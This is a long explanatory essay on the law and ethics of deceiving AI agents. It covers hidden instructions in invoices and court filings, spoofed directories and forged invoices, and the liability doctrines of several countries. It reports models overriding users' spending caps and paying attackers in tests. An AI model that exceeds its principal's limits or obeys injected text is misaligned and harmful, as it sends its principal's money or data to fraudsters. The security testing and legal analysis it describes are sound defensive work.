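# When someone deceives an AI agent: legal and moral responsibility

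## How an AI agent is deceived, and who is involved

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that reads material, decides what to do about it and acts through other programs on someone's behalf. Companies and individuals use agents to sort email, buy goods, write code and pay bills. Because an agent acts on what it reads, an outsider who controls some of that material can make it act against the person it serves, for example by sending money to the wrong account or passing on a confidential file. Courts have dealt with frauds on clerks and employees for centuries, but in those cases a person read or heard the lie. When only software reads it, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the fraudster has deceived anyone, who must bear the loss, and who besides the fraudster is at fault.

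AI now often sits between fraudsters and their targets, as Arzu Abbasova described in December 2026 in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank in London. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration and its website came down, fraudsters put up copies of the site. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported in June that some of the copies were appearing in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. A shopper who got such an answer could still look at the site and decide not to buy, but an agent can find a supplier and complete the purchase on its own, so that check can disappear. The volume is still small. The department store John Lewis says that searches from AI agents have reached 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

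### Commands and data in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces more of them. To make an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model one long sequence containing the system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever set the agent up), the user's request, a list of tools the model may use and any documents the task needs. The model outputs either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one that opens an attachment, looks up a supplier or pays money into an account. The program carries out the tool request, adds the result to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

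The weakness lies in that single sequence. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing for lawyers by Bush and Gray, describes it as "a single, undifferentiated token stream" with no enforced boundary between instructions the model should follow and material it should only analyse. Conventional software mostly keeps the two apart. An accounting program that reads an account number from a form puts it in a field and never runs it as a command. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no second channel. Makers label the system prompt and train their models to give it priority, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the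 priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

An attacker may need only a small bank transfer to deceive a bank's AI assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the Dutch digital bank Bunq, in which the testers sent a customer two cents and wrote instructions in the short description that accompanies a transfer. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description along with the other records, and the model followed the instructions. The assistant then sent the customer a phishing message. No criminal was involved, as Vissers and Van hamme work for a security firm and were looking for the flaw.

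Security writers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the system under attack. An injected instruction is the command in the content. An untrusted input is anything an agent reads that does not come from someone entitled to instruct it, even if it is honest.

### One invoice, three tricks

In a hypothetical case from RUSI's commentary, a very small business has an AI agent pay its routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions, the agent follows them, and the money goes to the fraudster. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or approved any individual payment. Suppose the business owes £900 to a regular supplier, and the fraudster has three ways of getting that money.

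- Variant A, an injected instruction. The fraudster sends a copy of the supplier's invoice. Every line that a person could see is accurate, including the supplier's bank details. Text invisible to a human reader orders the agent to pay a different account.
- Variant B, a spoofed tool. The invoice is the supplier's own. Before paying, the agent looks up the supplier's account in an online directory. The directory is a fake that the fraudster runs, and it returns the fraudster's account number.
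- Variant C, a forged input. The fraudster sends an invoice in the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number printed on it in plain sight. It contains no hidden text and no command.

The sum and variants B and C are additions to RUSI's case, included because the method of deception might matter. In variant A, a human clerk would have paid the right account. In variant B, a clerk who trusted the directory would probably have been deceived. In variant C, a clerk would have read exactly what the agent read and might well have paid.

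Real attacks blur these distinctions. A fake tool can return commands as well as false facts, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, therefore defines indirect prompt injection as placing malicious instructions in "the data or tools" that a model uses. Hidden text can also be a false fact rather than a command. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden insertions meant for screening software. More than nine in ten of those insertions were false facts, such as invented skills and jobs, and the rest were instructions to the software. A hidden false fact belongs with variant C, even though no human reader would notice it.

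The fraudster in each variant is the deceiver, the outsider who supplies the misleading material. The business is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and sets its powers. That may be the business itself, but if an outside bookkeeping firm runs the agent for its clients, the bookkeeper is the deployer and the business is still the principal. The maker is the company that built the model or the agent product, which may come from different companies. A bank and an unpaid supplier are less directly involved, but both have an interest in who pays. In law, an "agent" is ordinarily a person whom a principal has empowered to act for them, and software does not gain that status just by being called an agent.

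### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) gives the year as 1977. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The company wanted statistics on how customers used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, which also held the customers' billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

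Hardy traced the accident to a program that "serves two masters". The compiler held some authority from the company and some from the user, and had no way to keep them apart, so it used the company's permission to write to a file the user had named. The term "confused deputy" now means a program that an outsider induces to misuse its legitimate powers.

The paying agent fits the description in all three variants. The business gives it the power to pay, the fraudster supplies the account number, and the bank sees a valid instruction from a permitted source. Semgrep, a software security company, expects the spread of AI agents to produce such deputies "at superhuman rates".

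Calling an AI agent a confused deputy does not show that it or its principal was deceived, because a deputy can go wrong without any false statement. Hardy's user told no lie and only typed a file name, which is neither true nor false, where the compiler accepted one. Variant A looks a good deal like Hardy's case, but variants B and C depend on a plain falsehood.

Hardy also asked "Who is to blame?" He cleared the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct when its programmer wrote it. It became wrong later, when the company added the licence. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Both decisions were reasonable, but together they caused the problem. A deployer makes the same sort of change by letting an agent that previously only summarised invoices pay them.

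### What investigators found in 2026

The broadest evidence comes from Google, which in April 2026 reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases, had a model sort the results by intent and then reviewed them by hand. Most of what they found was harmless or merely pushy, such as pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems off a site. A small number of pages made crude attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* discussed these findings alongside work by the security firm Forcepoint. Neither team saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns,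 but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that attackers share tools. Forcepoint also said that the danger grows with the agent's powers, so an agent that can make payments is a better target than one that can only summarise.

An archive of public web pages does not contain private email, which is how most invoices arrive. The evidence on deception by email and on fraud aimed directly at money comes from companies that sell defences and have some interest in alarming their customers, but the examples they give are specific.

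Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as documentation for a piece of code, with hidden instructions that presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at stake. Four paid. (Newer models are not obviously safe. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' own policies to lift spending caps.) The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the fee the site requested, so they are poor evidence that any agent outside the test had paid. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It is the closest of these cases to variant B, although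 it was a fake website and also contained hidden commands. Two of the 26 models took it for genuine, each under different conditions, but none did when the testers supplied the real site for comparison.

Attacks by email more closely resemble the £900 invoice. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an example from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add an urgent task, a change to a supplier's payment details. This is nearly variant A, except that an employee would still have had to send the money. Mascellino names no victim or sum. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes in more detail another campaign, which Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails went to financial controllers, appeared to come from their own chief executives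 or founders, and enclosed invoices for about $88,000. They also contained hidden instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message to an address apparently meant to be for accounts payable. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no loss from the campaign.

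Plain forgery is also still common. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts staff to pay nearly $50,000 on a forged invoice in the name of the software company ServiceNow. The emails included an invented exchange between the two firms' executives. They were aimed at people, and the false claims were in the visible text. An agent that handles an accounts inbox will receive such emails too, which makes variant C the most ordinary of the three.

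### Wrong, loss and blame

Disputes about such cases often mix three questions: who did wrong, who bears the loss, and who deserves blame. There is hardly any doubt that the fraudster did wrong in every variant, and the legal argument is over which wrong it was. Fraudsters are hard to find and harder to sue, so the business bears the £900 loss unless some rule shifts it to the bank, the deployer or the maker. Such a rule need not find any of them at fault. Some payment rules, for example, make banks reimburse victims of fraud. Blame is a moral judgment, and an owner who gave an agent unrestricted access to the company's account and never looked at it again may deserve some, whether or not a court would find the owner at fault.

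Bush and Gray report that two lawyers in Brazil hid text in a court petition to influence Galileu, an AI tool that helps judges draft decisions. Galileu detected the text and blocked it. Nobody acted on the text or lost anything because of it, yet in May 2026 a labour court fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) and referred them to the bar association. The court found that inserting the command breached their duty of good faith, whether or not it had any effect.

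A claim in deceit would have failed on those facts. Deceit is the civil wrong of causing someone loss by lying to them. In English law and the systems that descend from it, the claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, by words or conduct, and intended the claimant to act on it. The claimant must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Carelessness alone is not enough, as the House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* in 1889. Finally, the claimant must have acted on the statement, which lawyers call reliance, and suffered a loss as a result. American courts generally also require that the reliance was justifiable.

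The first item on that list is hard to show in Variant A, because the hidden text is an order, and an order is neither true nor false. A claimant would have to argue that the order falsely implies that it comes from someone with the right to give it. Variants B and C each contain an obvious false statement, and the fraudster's knowledge, the intention and the loss are easy to show. Reliance is hard to show in all three variants, because nobody at the business read the hidden text, the directory's answer or the forged invoice before the £900 was gone.

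## The view that a machine cannot be deceived

On one view, the fraudster deceived nobody, because nobody at the business read the fraudster's material. To deceive someone is to make them believe something false, and a machine has no beliefs. A person who feeds it false information may be stealing from its owner or tampering with its workings, but is not deceiving it. Nor has that person deceived the owner, who was not considering the transaction at the time. English lawyers developed this argument for parking meters, vending machines and cash machines, decades before AI agents began paying invoices.

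### Deception as a false belief

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the fullest defence of the view. Its *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1999) treats deception as "the inducing of a false belief", and belief as a psychological fact that legal analysis cannot supply where it is missing. Before 1968, English prosecutors charged fraudsters with obtaining property by a "false pretence", a phrase that describes what the fraudster did. According to the Commission's *Fraud* (2002), the committee behind the Theft Act 1968 preferred "deception" because it wanted to direct attention to the effect on the victim's mind. Deception in this sense requires a victim with a mind, which a machine lacks.

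The Law Commission applied the same test to people. In *Charles*, a House of Lords case of the 1970s, a man whose account was overdrawn used a cheque card to buy gambling chips. The card obliged his bank to pay, and the club's manager testified that the club made no enquiries about customers' credit. The judges held by three to two that Charles had deceived the club, because it would have refused the card if it had known he had no authority to use it. The Commission thought this was wrong because someone who does not care about the state of a customer's account has no false belief about it, even if they would have acted differently had they known the truth.

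That argument matters for AI agents. The paying agent would probably have acted differently if it had received the right account number, but a vending machine would also have kept the chocolate if its sensor had detected that the coin was foreign. In both cases the false input caused the loss, but on the Commission's view that is not enough to make it deception.

The Law Commission also did not think that lying to a machine was a distinct kind of wrong. If one person uses a foreign coin to get goods from a vending machine and another opens it with a screwdriver, both have stolen the contents. The Commission called it "absurd" to distinguish them on the ground that only the first misrepresents anything. In an informal paper in 2000, it had tried extending deception to cover machines, but it gave this up when the people it consulted found the idea too artificial. The British Computer Society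 had already responded to an earlier proposal by asking whether a player who tilts a pinball machine deceives it about where the horizontal is.

### The English cases

The rule that a machine cannot be deceived has less support in case law than its reputation suggests. The usual authority is *Davies v Flackett* (1973), in which a motorist left an automatic car park without paying. The case stands for the proposition that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, but the court left open whether this was also true under the Theft Acts. In 1999 the Law Commission described the rule as apparently settled but admitted that there was "little direct authority" for it. It cited a trial judge's 1972 ruling that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception.

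*Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004) involved much more money. According to the Law Gazette's *Criminal* (2004), a law report, Holmes allegedly used two colleagues' passwords to send more than $15 million from his employer, a German bank, to an account in Amsterdam. The receiving bank credited the money subject to a reservation, which it lifted after Holmes confirmed in three messages that the transfer was authorised. Germany asked for his extradition, so the English court had to decide whether the alleged conduct would have been a crime in England. *Theft Act 1968, Section 15A* (1968) made it an offence to obtain a money transfer "by any deception". Holmes argued that he had deceived only a computer.

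The court agreed that under English law nobody can deceive a machine, but Holmes lost because the court held that the three messages had deceived human beings. On that reasoning, the same scheme would have fallen outside section 15A if the Amsterdam bank's system had released the money automatically.

The same accident of procedure could decide the invoice cases. Suppose the agent only prepares the £900 payment, and the owner looks at the payee's name and account number before approving it. The owner believes that the number belongs to the supplier, so the fraudster has deceived a person. If the agent pays without asking, the owner forms no such belief, although the fraudster has done the same thing.

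### Theft instead of fraud

A fraudster can still be liable even if a machine cannot be deceived. A person who hands over property because of a lie has usually consented to the transfer, which is why the law needed a crime of deception alongside theft. But a machine's owner who knows nothing of a transaction has not been deceived into consenting to it. If the machine cannot consent on the owner's behalf either, the taking looks like ordinary theft.

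The High Court of Australia reasoned this way in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). Kennison had closed his bank account but kept the card, and used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine. The machine was offline, and the bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 in that state to anyone with a card and the matching PIN. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented. The court upheld his conviction for larceny, the older common-law form of theft. It held that the bank had made the fraud easier by programming the machine this way, but had not agreed to give money to people without accounts. No employee with the power to agree had done so, and StudentVIP's *Criminal Law and Procedure Exam Notes* say the court held that the machine had no authority to consent for the bank.

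Prosecutors still have to prove the lack of consent. In an Irish case, a man withdrew €13,600 in June 2012 during a fault at Ulster Bank that let customers take out unlimited cash without reducing their balances. The judge dismissed the theft charge, according to the Irish Examiner's *Case over ATM withdrawals dismissed*, partly because the State had not proved that the bank did not consent to the withdrawals. The State had also failed to prove that the bank existed. The ruling concerned the evidence in one trial and does not contradict *Kennison*. But a business that has told its agent to pay invoices below £1,000 without asking has delegated more to the machine than the Australian bank in *Kennison* did, so a defendant could argue more strongly that the business consented.

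Theft also fits banknotes better than bank transfers. Steel (2008), in *Taking Possession*, notes that larceny does not cover intangible property such as debts, and a bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The English law of theft does cover intangible property, but in *Preddy* (1996) the House of Lords held that a transfer extinguishes one debt and creates a different one, so the recipient does not obtain property that belonged to the victim. Parliament responded that year by adding section 15A, but the new offence required deception. A theft charge over the £900 would have been harder than one over a stolen chocolate bar, but not hopeless, because English courts had sometimes treated an unauthorised debit as theft of the account holder's claim on the bank.

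The gap in the law was clearer for services. A person who used a false coin to run a launderette washing machine stole no property and deceived no human being. In 1993 the Law Commission asked banks, insurers and British Telecom whether false information given to machines called for a new offence, and found no system that needed one. By 1999 it had changed its mind because of the internet. In 2002 it pointed out that someone who paid an internet provider with another person's card details might commit no offence.

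### How legislatures filled the gap

Some legislatures kept the word "deception" but broadened its definition. In New South Wales it includes conduct that causes a computer or other machine to make a response that the person has no authority to cause, so liability under this definition depends on authority. Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of 2 million* describes a customer who withdrew millions he did not have and received a sentence of four and a half years. He had not deceived the bank in the ordinary sense, so the prosecution relied on the broader definition. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the convictions in 2016.

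Britain already had similar rules for forged documents and false VAT papers given to machines. The Commission recommended a broader change that would remove the requirement of deception altogether, and the Fraud Act 2006 moved the focus from the victim's state of mind to the offender's.

Germany kept its fraud offence as it was and put another beside it. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires a human being who makes a mistake and disposes of property because of it. In 1986 the legislature added section 263a, computer fraud, with the same basic maximum of five years in prison. The offender must intend an unlawful gain and must damage someone's assets by influencing the result of a data-processing operation. The section lists four ways of doing so:

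- configuring the program incorrectly;
- using incorrect or incomplete data;
- using data without authority, as when a thief enters the number of a stolen card;
- influencing the course of the processing in some other unauthorised way.

If "without authority" were read literally, any breach of a bank's terms could be a crime. German courts therefore generally ask whether the same act towards a person would have been deception. The Federal Court of Justice applied this test to cash machines in 2001, imagining a bank clerk who considers only what the machine checks. A genuine cardholder who withdraws money that he does not intend to repay does not commit computer fraud, because the machine does not check his intentions and the imaginary clerk would not consider them. German law thus accepts that the machine was not deceived, but uses the hypothetical deception of a person to limit the offence.

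Japan added article 246-2 to its Penal Code in 1987 for much the same reason, since ordinary fraud under article 246 requires a deceived person. The new article covers someone who profits by giving false information or an improper command to a computer used in another's business and so creating a false electronic record of property rights. It also covers putting such a record to use. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for fraud. Taking cash from a machine with a stolen card is still theft.

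Chinese law has no separate offence of computer fraud, so courts and scholars must choose between theft and fraud. In spring 2008, a Guangzhou court convicted Xu Ting of theft, and sentenced him to five years on a retrial, for withdrawing about 175,000 yuan from a faulty cash machine that charged his account one yuan for every thousand he withdrew. Weeks later, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecuting authority, classed using a found bank card at a cash machine as credit card fraud. Zhang Mingkai, a criminal law scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that using a found card this way should also be theft, because fraud requires a deceived person and a machine cannot be one. Liu Xianquan, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, replies that a cash machine does part of a clerk's work when it recognises customers. In his view, exploiting a mistake in that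 recognition is fraud, while exploiting a mechanical fault is theft.

### The three invoices

Variant A, the hidden order, fits the view well because the text asserts nothing openly and its effect on the agent is naturally described as manipulation. The phrase "improper command" in the Japanese article describes it closely, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the bank's record of the payment was false, which is not obvious when the instruction came from a permitted source. In Germany the fourth alternative seems to fit best, but the comparison with a person is awkward because no person could have seen the text. If the imaginary clerk could read everything the agent read, he would find an order on a supplier's invoice to pay a different account. He would obey only if he thought it came from his employer or the supplier, in which case the fraudster would have deceived him about its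 source.

A cash machine checks a card, a number and a limit, so a court can say what that clerk should consider. But nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, because it may question a changed account number in one email and accept it in the next.

In variant B, the fake directory supplies incorrect data, so it falls under the second German alternative, and it also gives false information in the Japanese sense. On the view that machines cannot be deceived, the fraudster has rigged a source the agent consults, much as someone might tamper with the scale a vending machine uses to weigh coins.

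Variant C is the hardest case for this view. Suppose the fraudster sends the same forged invoice to two businesses. At one, a clerk reads it and pays, which is plainly deception. At the other, an agent pays, and on this view the fraudster has deceived nobody, even though he told the same lie for the same purpose and may not have known which business used an agent. A criminal court could convict him of an attempt if he expected a human reader, but there is no civil claim for attempted deceit.

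A defender of the view can accept the difference. Criminal law often gives one dishonest plan different names depending on how it works out, and the name matters little where the legislature has filled the gap. German fraud and German computer fraud carry the same basic maximum penalty, and a victim can generally sue for damages based on either offence. English civil law has no such ready substitute for deceit, so the name matters more there. However, Pinsent Masons reported that an English judge did find a misrepresentation to a company's computer in *Renault v Fleetpro*.

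### Whether a language model can be persuaded

The machines in these cases did very little; a cash machine, for example, compares a number with a stored number. A language model can compare an invoice with last month's, point out that the bank details have changed, request an explanation, and proceed if the explanation is plausible. No model in Zscaler's tests mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one when it had both to compare, and a person would respond to the evidence in the same way. If a fraudster has to give an agent reasons, and better reasons are more likely to succeed, then it seems fair to say that the fraudster persuades the agent, and Zhang's argument about cash machines may not apply to agents.

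Defenders of this view can reply that persuasion without belief is only causation. A clerk persuaded by a fraudster pays because of something the clerk believes, whereas a model that produces a payment request in response to a fraudster's carefully worded email does so because of tokens and learned weights. The model is sensitive to reasons because it was trained on the writing of people who had reasons, and it can produce the same behaviour without believing anything. Variant A lends this some support, since an agent that pays a stranger because of a bare order in invisible text has not weighed anything that a person would call a reason.

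But variant A supports the reply only in its own case. In variant C, the agent may have checked the supplier's name, matched the amount to an order and used the printed account number because everything else agreed. If it would also have dropped that number on learning that it was false, then its acceptance of the number worked in most ways like a clerk's belief. Whether anything is missing depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that as well as about how to define deception. The *Charles* argument does not settle the question either, because the club's manager in that case was indifferent to the facts, whereas an agent that checks bank details is at least not ignoring them. The argument that a machine cannot be deceived is therefore much weaker for a forged invoice than for a foreign coin.

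Even if the objection fully succeeded, it would not be enough to give the business a claim. It would show that the fraudster had deceived the agent, but the agent has no money and has lost nothing. The owner, who has lost £900, held no false belief about the invoice when the payment went out.

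## The view that lying to the agent is lying to its principal

The opposite view treats an AI agent like a clerk who receives information for a business. A fraudster who lies in a letter to a clerk cannot escape responsibility just because the employer never saw it. On this view, a fraudster who lies to the agent also lies to the business, even if the owner knew nothing about the invoice.

English law already contains most of the rules this argument relies on. *Careless Whispers and (Sweet) Little Lies* (Foxton, 2025), a lecture by a judge of the Commercial Court in London, describes the typical claim as one in which the defendant makes a false statement to the claimant "or someone acting on the claimant's behalf", and one of them relies on it. It is also enough to lie to a third party, intending the lie to reach the claimant and the claimant to act on it.

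A defender of the view could treat the agent as a mere channel, like a letterbox. That would help to show that the fraudster made a statement to the business, but not that the business relied on it, because a letter can't persuade a business if nobody reads it. To establish reliance, the defender has to say that the agent reads messages on the business's behalf, so that when the agent accepts an account number, the business has accepted it.

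The owner's lack of belief about the invoice may matter less than it once did. In *Zurich v Hayward* (2016), an insurer suspected that an injured man was exaggerating but settled his claim because a court might believe him. The Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement. Foxton thinks the old rule that a claimant in deceit must have been deceived "cannot survive" that decision, though he is uneasy about the result. He set a limit in a 2020 case on negligent misstatement, where a leasing company had refused to sign a contract until a school supplied a letter confirming that the school had the power to enter into it. Because the letter did not affect the company's view of the risk, Foxton held that the company's insistence on it was not enough, even though there would have been no contract without it. A statement must therefore still influence someone's assessment, and in the invoice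 cases only the agent makes an assessment.

### Renault v Fleetpro

In the leading English case on lying to a computer, Fleetpro Technical Services ran a scheme that let members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families buy new Renaults at a discount. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Fleetpro ordered 217 cars in ten months, but only three were for people who qualified. Russell Thoms, its sole director and only employee, used a website to pass the discount on to other internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public. Renault UK sued Fleetpro and Thoms for deceit and put its loss at almost £700,000.

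Thoms emailed each order to a sales executive at Renault UK with the code "BALPA" or the number 46172, either of which marked the buyer as eligible. The executive printed the email, and an assistant typed the order into the company's computer. The computer then automatically recorded the order as part of the discount scheme and sent it to Renault's French parent, which built the car. The judge, Richard Seymour QC, called the assistant "the last human brain in contact with the claim" that an order qualified.

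Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) quotes his test, under which the machine must be "acting on behalf of the claimant" and must be set up so that it would not have processed the transaction in the same way if it had received the correct information. Renault UK's computer met this test because it treated an order as discounted only when it received the code.

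The test is only whether the truth would have changed the result, so the machine need not believe anything. The Law Commission had rejected much the same reasoning for people when it criticised the *Charles* decision on cheque cards, but Seymour accepted it for a machine.

The defendants replied that Renault UK had chosen to process the orders, and some evidence supported them. A similar scheme for Microsoft had produced five sales in three years, and Seymour found that two of Renault UK's staff either understood what Fleetpro was doing or shut their eyes to it. He nevertheless followed a 1914 ruling that a liar has no defence merely because the claimant's agent knew the truth.

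Renault UK still recovered nothing, because it could not prove a loss. It had made a profit on every car, and the factory had built most or all of them only because Fleetpro ordered them. *Deceit* (Tettenborn, 2007), a note to fellow academics, explains that Renault UK had not shown that it would otherwise have persuaded the same customers to pay the standard price. The court also could not make Fleetpro hand over its gains, because that remedy required a fiduciary relationship, in which Fleetpro owed Renault UK loyalty. Fleetpro therefore kept its profit, an outcome SCL thought "rather harsh".

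The business in the invoice cases would not have that difficulty, since it has lost £900 and still owes the supplier. But *Renault* is a weak authority. One judge decided it at first instance, and because the claim failed for lack of loss, his view about machines did not affect the result. Two people had also handled each order before the computer did. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) still cites the case to support the view that a system can rely on a statement nobody reads. However, the Danish tax authority failed to prove such reliance in a £1.4 billion claim, which goes to appeal in March 2027.

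Seymour's test is also harder to apply to a language model than to Renault UK's computer. An engineer could read the ordering program and see what the code "BALPA" did. To find out what an agent would have done with a truthful invoice, someone would have to run it again with the account number correctly labelled as a stranger's. They would probably have to do this many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. In variant C, the forged invoice, most runs would presumably end without a payment. If the agent often paid anyway, the loss would seem to be due less to the forged number and more to the agent's poor design.

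### Fraud without a victim who believes

Section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, reproduced in UNODC's *Fraud by false representation*, sets out the criminal rule. The offender must dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the offender must know that it is or might be. Under subsection (5), a court may regard a representation as made if someone submits it, "or anything implying it", to a system or device "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no human receives it.

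The explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) record that the Law Commission considered a provision on representations to machines unnecessary, although it was unsure whether anyone could make one. The final Act included this subsection to cover cases such as a person entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. Its drafters chose general words because they thought it artificial to separate software from older systems, such as the post, in which a false statement might also never reach a human. An AI agent that reads an inbox and makes payments fits those words easily.

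The offence does not depend on whether the lie succeeds. Someone who pays with a credit card they have no right to use falsely represents that they have that right, and under the notes, it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived. *Fraud Act 2006*, the CPS's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, applies the same rule to machines, with the example of a shopper who gives a supermarket's website false card details. Prosecutors must show that the defendant communicated the false representation to a person or a machine, but not that anyone believed it or lost anything. The fraudster in variant C would therefore commit the offence by sending the invoice, even if the agent flagged it and paid nothing. The security testers who sent two cents to a customer of the bank Bunq would not commit it, because they did not intend a gain or a loss of the kind the Act requires.

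Section 2(5) gives this view limited support. Parliament accepted that a person can address a lie to a machine, but it did so in an offence that no longer requires deception, so it did not have to decide whether the machine's owner has been deceived. The subsection also applies only "for the purposes of this section", so a business suing for deceit cannot rely on it when no human read the lie.

New South Wales defines deception more broadly. Under section 192B of the state's Crimes Act 1900, as set out in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 192B Crimes Act 1900*, intentionally or recklessly causing an unauthorised response from a computer counts as deception. A prosecutor relying on this part of the definition does not have to identify a false statement, which helps in variant A, where the only misleading material may be a hidden instruction. The dispute would instead be about whether the person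 was authorised to cause the agent's response. A business that publishes an address for invoices allows strangers to make its agent open and read them, but it hardly authorises them to choose where its money goes.

### Materiality in American wire fraud

American federal prosecutors would probably charge the invoice fraud as wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences. The statute does not mention machines. In *Neder v United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, meaning that it must have "a natural tendency to influence" the recipient's decision or be capable of influencing it. A forged account number can therefore be material even if the agent spots the forgery. The Court also held that prosecutors need not prove that a victim justifiably relied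 on the falsehood or suffered damage.

Materiality does seem to assume a decision-maker. The court in *Neder* drew on a two-part definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under the first part, a matter is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it. That test suits variant C but is awkward for text that no person can see. Under the second part, a matter is also material if the speaker knows that the recipient is likely to regard it as important, even if a reasonable person would not. A fraudster who writes hidden text for an AI agent knows what is likely to influence it. Whether software can "regard" anything as important is part of the old argument about machine belief, but a court could avoid that question by asking whether the text was capable of changing the business's payment.

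The Supreme Court has not decided whether fraud requires misleading a human being. In *United States v Lowson*, a New Jersey case, prosecutors charged ticket brokers whose software posed as thousands of individual buyers and defeated the puzzles that ticket sites use to keep out bots. The judge refused to dismiss the wire fraud charges in 2010, and the defendants pleaded guilty soon afterwards, so no appeal court examined the theory.

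*United States v Eisenberg* reached the opposite result, though for a different reason. Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a cryptocurrency token and then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings from Mango Markets, a lending platform run by software. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the trial judge acquitted him of wire fraud. The platform had no rule against what he did, and its software had measured the actual market value of his holdings at that moment, so prosecutors had not proved a false representation. On that reasoning, a defendant can profit from an automatic system without lying to it. The fake directory in variant B differs because it gives the agent a wrong account number.

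American criminal law would also have treated Fleetpro more severely than the English civil court did. In *Kousisis v United States* (2025), a contractor and his company had won public painting work with false promises about their suppliers. They had done the painting, but the Supreme Court still upheld their wire fraud convictions. A person who obtains property through a material lie can be guilty without intending to leave the victim worse off, so Renault UK's profit on each car would have been no defence.

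### Hidden instructions in a Connecticut court

A Connecticut judge has punished a litigant for hidden instructions that no AI system at the court ever read. Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, filed a motion in July 2026 containing tiny white text on a white background. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as a mistake that needed correcting. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of blank space while reading the file on paper.

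Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more of it in later filings, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing in which he hoped the court could not see it. He said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe the audit explanation.

Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order of 6 August at length. Spader began from the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, and Elliott had added a second message that neither could see. Spader compared this to approaching a judge without the other side's knowledge. He added that Elliott could have used visible words to address someone's use of AI, and that hiding them was itself evidence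 of a malicious purpose. Connecticut's new court rules on AI covered unreliable output, such as invented cases, but not tampering with the input, so Spader relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

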